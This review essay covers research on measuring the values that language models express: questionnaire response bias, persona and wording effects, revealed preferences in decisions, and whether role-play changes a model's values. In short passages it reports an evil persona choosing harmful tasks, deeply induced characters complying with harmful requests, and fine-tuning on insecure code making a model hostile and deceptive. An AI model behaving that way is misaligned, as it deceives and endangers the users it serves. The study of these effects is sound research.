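Shao and colleagues gave nine models each questionnaire five times per language and trained a classifier to identify a model from its answers. The classifier was right about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. They conclude that models have stable and distinctive response profiles.

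This is compatible with Meyer and colleagues' results, because a bias can be as repeatable as a trait. If one model answers 4 to every item and another answers 3, a classifier can tell them apart perfectly, though neither has expressed any priorities. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias tends to keep the same direction and size within the same type of questionnaire. Shao and colleagues' classifier also identified models 67% to 78% of the time just from which items they left unanswered.

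The usual statistic for reliability, Cronbach's alpha, has the same weakness. It is high when answers to a questionnaire's items rise and fall together. Across 29 personality and risk tests, Meyer and colleagues found that models' answers to different items agreed less on tests with a more even mix of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items (r = −0.95, against −0.41 in people). On tests with almost no reverse-keyed items, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally consider good. On balanced tests, the agreement between items was close to zero.

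But response bias can't explain everything Shao and colleagues found. Their models generally scored high on concern for everyone's welfare and low on sadistic impulses and moral disengagement, a readiness to excuse harmful behavior. A model that favored high numbers would have scored high on all three. The profile the models share seems to depend on the content of the questions, while some of the differences between models may come from bias. Shao and colleagues don't separate the effects of content and bias in their main analysis, and Meyer and colleagues tested personality and attitudes to risk instead of values, so we don't know how large the bias is on value questionnaires.

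### Persona effects after a change of wording

If wording changes a model's answers by the same amount for every persona, comparisons between personas remain valid. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested a related question on models from seven open families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. They changed one persona attribute at a time, such as risk tolerance, and measured how much the log odds of choosing option A over option B changed. For example, the log odds rise by 1 when the probability of A rises from 50% to 73%.

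They then compared each base model with its post-trained version. A *gain* is the number by which training multiplies a persona effect. With a gain of 2, an attribute that moves the base model's log odds by 0.5 moves the trained model's by 1. A single gain for all 57 attributes predicted the trained models' persona effects on unseen questions fairly well, with 64% to 79% less squared error than predicting no effect. Giving each attribute and type of question its own gain improved the predictions by at most 3.1 percentage points, and the improvement was robustly significant in only two of the seven families.

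Rewording the prompt made these detailed gains less useful. Zhou and colleagues fitted them under two prompt templates, then applied them to a reworded one, allowing a single overall rescaling. In all six families they tested, gains fitted afresh on the new wording predicted better than the old ones. In three families, the old gains did worse than using one gain for everything. Other changes reduced their usefulness less. When they replaced only the example questions, the old gains still helped in four of the six families.

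The similarities between the old and new gains were 0.97 to 0.99, but subtracting the average gain reduced them to between 0.15 and 0.63. An invented example shows why the higher figures are misleading. Suppose the gains for age, religion and income are 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8 under one wording and 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2 under another. The usual measure of similarity is 0.99 because all the gains are close to 2. But religion has the largest gain under the first wording and the smallest under the second, and if we subtract the average of 2 from each gain, the correlation is −1.

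The pattern of multipliers didn't carry over after rewording, so a researcher can't assume that the attributes with the most influence under one prompt will also have the most influence under another. This doesn't show that persona effects disappear after rewording, since a religious persona might still raise tradition scores under any wording. The surrounding description matters too. In the base models, when Zhou and colleagues put a trait statement into a full persona profile, it kept only 2% to 10% of the effect it had on its own.

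### Checks for a sound study

These problems suggest several checks for anyone who wants to show that a persona or context has changed a model's expressed values:

1. **Repeat the identical prompt.** The variation between repeats is the least that a change must exceed. At a temperature of 0 there may be none, and the variation between rewordings is then the better yardstick.
2. **Vary the order of the answers.** Shuffle the options separately for each item, and ask every pairwise choice in both orders.
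3. **Add reverse-keyed items.** For benevolence, one could describe a person who sees no reason to help those around them. If that isn't possible, report the scores both with and without subtracting each respondent's average.
4. **Give every persona every wording.** Suppose Joan of Arc scores 4 on tradition and Elvis 3 under one wording, and they score 3 and 2 under another. The wording matters, but the difference between them survives. If they score 2 and 3 instead, the persona effect depends on the wording, and neither result should stand alone.
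5. **Control the influence of earlier answers.** Ask each item in a fresh prompt, or use a new random item order for every respondent if the items must share one.
6. **Count the missing answers.** Report how often the model picks no option before any instruction forces it to, and do so for each item, since gaps tend to fall on particular values.
7. **Run the conditions at the same time.** Otherwise a provider's update to the model can look like an effect of the prompt. Record the exact model version as well.
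8. **Test the setting that the conclusion is about.** Röttger and colleagues recommend tests that match how people are likely to use the model, with claims limited to that use. A study of how a chatbot advises voters, for example, should include free-text advice to voters.

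## What counts as a real value change

Suppose a study passes every check on that list and finds that a model scores higher on tradition when it plays Joan of Arc. The scores have moved, but it takes a further argument to conclude that the model's values have changed. By Schwartz's definition, values apply across situations and guide what people do, so a change that appears on one questionnaire and nowhere else isn't a change in a value. The argument needs four premises:

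1. The shift is larger than the changes that repeating or rewording the question produces.
2. The shift appears under several ways of asking.
3. The shift shows in what the model does, as well as in what it reports about itself.
4. The shift is more than a correct description of how someone else would answer.

If all four hold, the role or context has changed the values the model expresses in general, not just its answers to one set of items.

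### A shift larger than the noise

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and the moral foundations, then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter to measure how much noise to expect. When they reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as 150 Americans who answered both versions, so some sensitivity to wording is normal. Reversing the order of the answer options changed answers more often. Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, close to the 17% expected from choosing at random among six options.

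A shift in a model's expressed values can be larger than the noise when averaged over many wordings but smaller than the noise in a single comparison. Suppose that rewording changes a model's tradition score with a standard deviation of 0.4, and a persona raises the average over many wordings from 3.0 to 3.5. With ten different wordings for each condition, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.18. The shift is almost three times that, so it is probably real. But if we compare a single wording with the persona and a single wording without it, the score with the persona will be lower about 19% of the time.

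Many persona effects are large in both senses. In the study by Gilg and colleagues, for example, the evil character's ranking of tasks was almost unrelated to the default ranking. The margin is smaller when only the task changes, as in the study by Trhlik and colleagues.

### Several ways of asking

Two ways of asking are independent only if they don't share a weakness. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave eight open models the 40-item and 21-item versions of Schwartz's questionnaire. The two rankings of the ten values correlated at 0.74 on average. This is weak confirmation because both versions describe people in short portraits and use the same scale, so anything that distorts one probably distorts the other.

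One such weakness is that the items make it obvious what they measure. Song and colleagues showed models each item next to the definition of a value or personality trait and asked whether the item measured it. On a scale where 1 means perfect identification, the models averaged about 0.7 for the value questionnaires and 0.8 for two personality questionnaires. A model that recognizes benevolence items can give them all the rating that training has made most acceptable.

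To test this, the researchers rewrote the items to hide what they measured. For example, an item that called a person talkative now describes someone who keeps a conversation going when everyone else has run out of things to say. They calculated η², the share of the variation in a model's ratings that depends on which value or trait an item belongs to. For personality, η² fell from 0.49 to 0.24, with about 0.09 expected by chance. For values, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, with 0.23 expected by chance, and that drop was not statistically significant.

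Post-training also had a smaller effect on the rewritten items in all four pairs of base and post-trained models. On average, it raised η² from 0.42 to 0.61 on the original value items but left it at 0.45 on the rewritten ones. All four pairs would show this pattern by chance 1 time in 16. If the result holds up, some of the orderliness that post-training adds to a model's values appears only when the item makes clear which value the model is rating.

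Finding a persona effect on both a 40-item and a 21-item questionnaire is weak evidence of a real value change. The evidence would be stronger if the effect also appeared in pairwise choices and in free text.

### What the model does

Song and colleagues also compared questionnaire scores with how the models tend to respond to ordinary users. They used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real questions and dilemmas from chatbot conversations and advice forums, each with five possible replies. For the dataset, 681 people had rated how close each reply was to their own thinking and filled in a questionnaire on their values. A reply counted as a security reply, for example, if people who valued security more also tended to identify with it more (a correlation of at least 0.30).

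The researchers then calculated how probable each model found each reply:

score(c) = mean over scenarios s of [ mean over replies r tagged with c of log P(r | s) ]

Here c is a value and P(r | s) is the probability that the model would write reply r in scenario s. A high score means that the model tends to favor replies that people who hold that value identify with. The ranking of the ten values by this score correlated at only 0.31 with the ranking from the 40-item questionnaire. The correlation ranged from −0.08 for one version of Qwen3 to 0.72 for the largest Qwen2.5 model. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than on the questionnaire.

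The score has a flaw that could account for part of the gap. Suppose a long security reply has a log-probability of −120 in one scenario, where its four alternatives are at −150. In another scenario, a short power reply is at −60 and its alternatives are at −40. The model prefers the security reply to its alternatives and disfavors the power reply, yet power scores higher. Averaging over many scenarios reduces this problem, and the gap between questionnaire and replies remained when the researchers adjusted for length. But that adjustment can't correct for some topics being more predictable than others.

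The replies also carry a weaker signal than a questionnaire does. When Song and colleagues used people's ratings of the replies instead of the models' probabilities, the value tags explained 8% of the variation, against 2% by chance. This is enough to show that the dataset measures something about values, and the models' probabilities showed no such structure. But a result as high as the 53% that the models reached on the questionnaire is unlikely.

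The researchers gave seven of the models personas, telling them to answer as a member of one of eight demographic groups. They then compared the shift in the ten values with how that group differs from others in the European Social Survey. In the table, 1 means the persona shifted the values in the same direction as in people, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite direction.

| Persona | 40-item questionnaire | Replies to users |
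|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university degree | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University degree | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The questionnaire shifts mostly resemble human differences, though they were more than three times as large relative to the spread of the ten values. The shifts in the replies average about zero. Song and colleagues call them incoherent, but the two figures in most pairs nearly cancel, which could happen if a persona prompt changed a model's replies in the same way whichever group it named. Men's and women's average values deviate from the overall average in opposite directions, so the similarity would then be positive for one sex and about equally negative for the other. The models may have reacted to having a persona, and hardly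 to which one it was.

Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their responses on three other tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighborhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another as they do in people (0.47 between sexism and racism, for example). But models with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations. The correlations come from only 16 models, so their exact size is uncertain. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people make models cautious in a way that a request for a reference letter doesn't.

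#### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Preferences fitted to a model's choices might predict its conduct better than ratings do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. It repeated the utility fitting of Mazeika and colleagues for four kinds of outcome: saving people of various religions, saving people of various nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and kind of outcome.

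The researchers then told each model that it was competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared 8,400 pairs of the resulting texts, one from each version, in both orders and without seeing the prompts, and decided by majority.

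| What differed between the two prompts | Share of wins for the version listed first | Combinations of model and task with a clear improvement (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Plea to do excellent work, or none | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

The models wrote no better for outcomes they had ranked highly. The confidence interval for the 51.2% runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so a small effect is possible, but it would be far below the effect of asking for excellent work. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference, and larger gaps in utility didn't produce larger gaps in quality. The models could have written better essays, since asking for excellent work improved on a prompt that the high-ranked outcomes failed to beat.

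Zhou and Ackerman conclude that fitted preferences don't work as motives. This follows for effort on writing tasks, but a preference can guide decisions without increasing effort. A translator who cares about pandas may translate equally well for every client and still give to a panda charity. Zhou and Ackerman cite Slama and colleagues (2026), who found something similar in models. The models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and in what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

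The writing did change when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. That text won only 40.5% of comparisons with a version that had no sponsor, even after the researchers removed refusals. They had chosen causes that developers probably train models to oppose, so an aversion to harm seems to affect what models do in a way that their ranking of nationalities doesn't.

#### Decisions that reveal a trade-off

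In another test, the decision itself was the behavior. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave two settings of GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout medical cases and asked them to diagnose a disease, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how probable the disease was. If that probability is p, the expected costs of the three actions are

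diagnose: (1 − p) × c_FP

rule out: p × c_FN

defer: c_D

where c_FP is the cost of a false alarm, c_FN the cost of a missed disease and c_D the cost of deferring. Suppose p is 0.2, a false alarm costs 1, a missed disease costs 5 and deferring costs 0.5. The expected costs are then 0.8, 1.0 and 0.5, so the model should defer. If deferring costs 2 instead, it should diagnose the disease. The researchers searched for the costs that best explained each model's decisions, and also asked the models what costs they were using.

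The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model, while the costs the models reported matched only 24% to 60%. This comparison favors the fitted costs because the researchers derived them from the decisions themselves. The models also almost always deferred in some of the medical domains, and any set of costs that assigns a low cost to deferring will match those decisions. Still, a model whose reported costs match only 24% of its decisions is a poor guide to what it will do.

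The fitted costs also changed with the prompt. When the researchers added a probability to it, even the model's own earlier estimate, the models became more decisive, as if they now considered deferring worse. They had no new information about the patient, so their apparent priorities depended on whether the prompt stated the uncertainty explicitly.

### Adopting a view or describing it

An anthropologist who has lived in a village for years can predict how the villagers will answer a survey without sharing their views. A model can also predict answers without sharing the views behind them, so when it answers a survey as a Jordanian would, we need to know whether it has adopted those views or is only describing them.

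Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, compared prompts that differ in exactly this respect. They gave four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey for 13 countries, in the language of the interviews there. One prompt mentioned no country. The others put one of these before the question:

- "I am from Jordan."
- "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
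- "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

For each answer, they measured the distance from the model's answer to the plain English question, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also calculated the *alignment*, which is how much closer the answer was to the real distribution of answers in that country than the plain English answer had been. A negative alignment means that it moved further away. Each cell gives the average shift, with the alignment in brackets:

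| Model | Language only | User is from the country | Model answers as if from it | Model predicts the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.137 (−0.005) | 0.166 (0.007) | 0.193 (0.031) | 0.261 (0.073) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.105 (−0.010) | 0.150 (0.018) | 0.192 (0.019) | 0.209 (0.019) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.128 (0.012) | 0.168 (0.038) | 0.216 (0.059) | 0.238 (0.075) |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.128 (−0.034) | 0.169 (−0.007) | 0.216 (0.020) | 0.255 (0.034) |

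In all four models, the answers moved furthest when the prompt asked for a prediction, which doesn't require the model to hold any view. In three of them, the predictions were also the most accurate. So a large or realistic shift under a persona isn't evidence that the model has adopted a value, because asking it to describe people works at least as well. Similarly, if young personas in Song and colleagues' questionnaire study shift a model's scores in the same direction as young Europeans' scores, the model may simply know what young Europeans are like.

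The alignment figures look small partly because they compare the model's single answer with the range of answers people in a country give. If half the population is at each end of a scale, any single answer is 0.5 away from the distribution. The gains were largest on religious questions and in countries like Jordan and Egypt, where people's answers differ most from the models' defaults. For Great Britain, Canada and the United States, the gains for GPT-5.4's predictions were only 0.010 to 0.025.

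Some of the change in a model's answers comes from the language of the prompt rather than the country it names. Translating the question shifted GPT-5.4's answers by 0.137 on average, compared with 0.193 when it answered as if it were from the country. A language can itself hint at a culture, so the translation effect isn't pure noise, but a study that compared an Arabic persona prompt with an English baseline would attribute the effects of both language and persona to the persona.

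When models answered as if from a country, their answers fell between their default answers and their predictions, at least in distance from the default. We would expect this if the models mixed their own defaults with a description of the country. Another possible explanation is that every prompt ended by telling unsure models to choose the option closest to "your view", which might have pulled the role-playing answers back towards the default. Wedgwood and colleagues compare each kind of answer with the baseline and with the survey, but comparing the role-playing answers directly with the predictions, question by question, would be more informative. If the two matched except where the model was unsure, there would be little reason to say that it had adopted the country's values.

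### Three hard cases

Applying the four premises to difficult cases shows where they work and where they need repair.

An actor playing a villain gives the same villainous speeches every night, answers interview questions in character, and robs a bank in the second act. The shift in the values he expresses is reliable, appears under several ways of asking, and affects what he does within the play. The only reason it isn't a real value change is that he is portraying someone else, which we can confirm by watching him after the show. We can't watch a model offstage in this way, because each of its replies comes from some context. But we can check whether a model playing a villain acts on the villain's values when they conflict with the assistant's.

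In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) review experiments that made this comparison. A model that plays Voldemort as an ordinary role still refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have induced the character more deeply complies. The review also cites Sturgeon and colleagues (2026), who found that playing historical figures such as Charles Darwin left a model's internal representations of what is true largely intact, while training that made a model broadly malicious changed them more. Intact representations suggest acting, since an actor who plays a believer in a flat Earth doesn't come to believe it. But Lampinen and colleagues (2026) found that a direction in the network that separates true from false claims also depends on which character is active, so the evidence is mixed.

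Whether the model was acting makes no difference to a user who receives dangerous instructions. But knowing whether it was acting helps predict what it will do next, for example whether it will stop once the scene ends.

Suppose a prompt tells a model, "You hate cheese." The model then gives cheese the lowest rating however the question is worded, chooses crackers over brie, and leaves parmesan out of its recipes. It isn't describing someone else's tastes, so it seems to satisfy all four premises, but most people would hesitate to say it has done more than follow an instruction.

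One reason to hesitate over the cheese example is that cheese is a matter of taste, while values in Schwartz's sense are broader goals. But the problem remains if we replace cheese with tradition, as in Rozen and colleagues' value anchoring. The fourth premise should therefore also exclude answers that merely repeat the prompt. To meet it, the model's answers would have to shift in cases that the prompt doesn't settle, such as how much it would have a character pay to avoid a cheese dinner with a friend, and those answers would have to be consistent with each other. Even then, the dislike would disappear if someone deleted the line from the prompt. The four premises don't specify whether a value must outlast its cause.

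Suppose a persona scores higher on generosity under every wording and on two kinds of questionnaire, but doesn't give more coins to beggars in stories. The persona describes itself as more generous, but this isn't enough to say that its values have changed. Before concluding that only the self-description changed, a researcher has to show that donations really didn't increase. Suppose donations vary between stories with a standard deviation of 2 coins, and the true increase is half a coin. With 100 stories with the persona and 100 without, the standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/100) ≈ 0.28 coins, so a standard significance test would miss the increase more often than not.

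The donation task could also measure a character's wealth instead of generosity. A generous character who is poor may give less than a selfish one who is rich, so the story should give both the same amount of money. If donations still don't rise in a large enough sample, the result resembles that of Song and colleagues' demographic personas, whose questionnaire answers shifted as expected while their replies to users didn't.

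### Three readings of the same scores

Even with this evidence, researchers can disagree about where a model's expressed values come from. The model may have a default orientation that shows through every role, it may have no values apart from those of the role or context, or most of the variation may come from the instrument. The scores for tradition below are invented to show what we'd see if each source acted alone. The model plays Joan of Arc and Elvis, and as each persona it answers a questionnaire and gives advice to users.

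| Source of the scores | Joan, questionnaire | Joan, advice | Elvis, questionnaire | Elvis, advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default orientation | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Role | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Instrument | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Role, but only on the questionnaire | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

Song and colleagues' persona results come closest to the last row, which doesn't fit any of the three readings on its own.

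#### A default that shows through

One reason to think models have a default is that they often return to it, whether in long role-plays or when their instructions and the user both favor a different value. Beckmann and Butlin connect this with the idea that post-training makes the helpful assistant a privileged character among the many that a model can play. Lu and colleagues found that four directions accounted for 70% of the differences between 275 roles in Gemma 2 27B, and that the most important one was the distance from the assistant. Similar results in two other models suggest that roles are variations around a center rather than unrelated characters.

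The default also appears in models' behavior. In Zhou and Ackerman's study, the models wrote worse for harmful causes without being asked to. Song and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training raised and lowered much the same values in the replies across their model pairs (an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 is identical).

The best reply is that the assistant is also a character, and that models can stop playing it. Fine-tuning a model only on insecure computer code can make it hostile and deceptive in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin also describe conversations that moved post-trained models into a similar character without any fine-tuning, and it was hard to bring the models back. If a few pages of text can replace the assistant character, it looks more like the role a model adopts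 most easily than a layer beneath all its other roles.

Gilg and colleagues' evil persona counts against the claim that the default shows through *every* role. Defenders of the claim can answer that choosing a harmful task is easier than carrying it out. That reply would fail if a model given only a persona prompt carried out harmful tasks as readily and as well as the assistant carries out ordinary ones, and kept doing so in long conversations.

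#### Values that belong to the role

In their 2023 paper, Kovač and colleagues compare a model to a quantum particle, which has no single state until someone measures it. On this view, prompts evoke different perspectives from a model, which has no values of its own to uncover. A perspective needn't belong to a person, since the model also learned from machine-written log files and from programs with thousands of contributors. This view would explain the strange priorities in C++ format and the very different rankings of Gemma's characters.

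Beckmann and Butlin also tested how a character persists. When a model writes a new token, it uses stored results from its processing of earlier tokens. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had come to talk as though it were conscious, and moved the stored results for the model's own earlier turns towards the assistant persona, without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered one always said it was a language model. The researchers call the result preliminary, and it comes from one model and one conversation, but it suggests that the character was held partly in the stored results and not in the weights alone.

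A model's weights turn each context into values, and the weights are the same in every conversation. A person who is strict at work and lenient at home still has a character, and that difference is part of it. Similarly, a model could have a stable pattern of responses to contexts even though no single ranking of values describes it. The stable order of the models in the study by Didenko and colleagues would be a coincidence if the models contributed nothing.

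A measurement in one context would count against this reading only if it predicted a model's values in others. Researchers could fit a model's ranking of values under a bare prompt, then test the model in dozens of new roles and compare how well the bare ranking and the role's description alone predict its values in each. If the bare ranking predicted better for most roles, the model would have values apart from its roles. Trhlik and colleagues found a high correlation between writing tasks, which is partial evidence for this, but their tasks didn't describe a character.

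#### Scores that come from the instrument

On the instrument reading, a ranking of a model's values mainly reflects the questionnaire, and a persona effect reflects how the questionnaire and the prompt interact. This reading draws on the most direct measurements. For some models, reversing the answer options changed most of their answers, and Meyer and colleagues traced most of the differences between models' personality scores to a preference for one end of the scale. Hiding what the items measured weakened the consistency that researchers had taken as a sign of stable traits. The priorities models reported matched as few as a quarter of their medical decisions.

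But a flaw in the instrument can't easily explain differences between roles when the instrument stays the same. Gilg and colleagues used one set of tasks and one choice format for all their characters, so a general preference for option A would have affected the mathematician and the slacker alike. Tests of conduct also have flaws, whether they use judges, as in Zhou and Ackerman's study, or reply probabilities, as in Song and colleagues'. When the results of a questionnaire and a test of conduct differ, we can't assume the questionnaire is at fault.

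It's also hard to separate the effects of the instrument from those of the context, because a questionnaire is itself a context that appears many times in a model's training data. An effect that doesn't depend on the content of the items, such as a preference for the first option, clearly comes from the instrument. But if a format makes a model rate power higher and kindness lower on items balanced for direction, its effect is more like that of a role.

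This reading would be hard to defend if two personas differed in the same direction and by a similar amount on a balanced questionnaire, in pairwise choices, and in free-text advice rated by people who didn't know which persona wrote it. No study in this literature has tested the same personas in all three ways.
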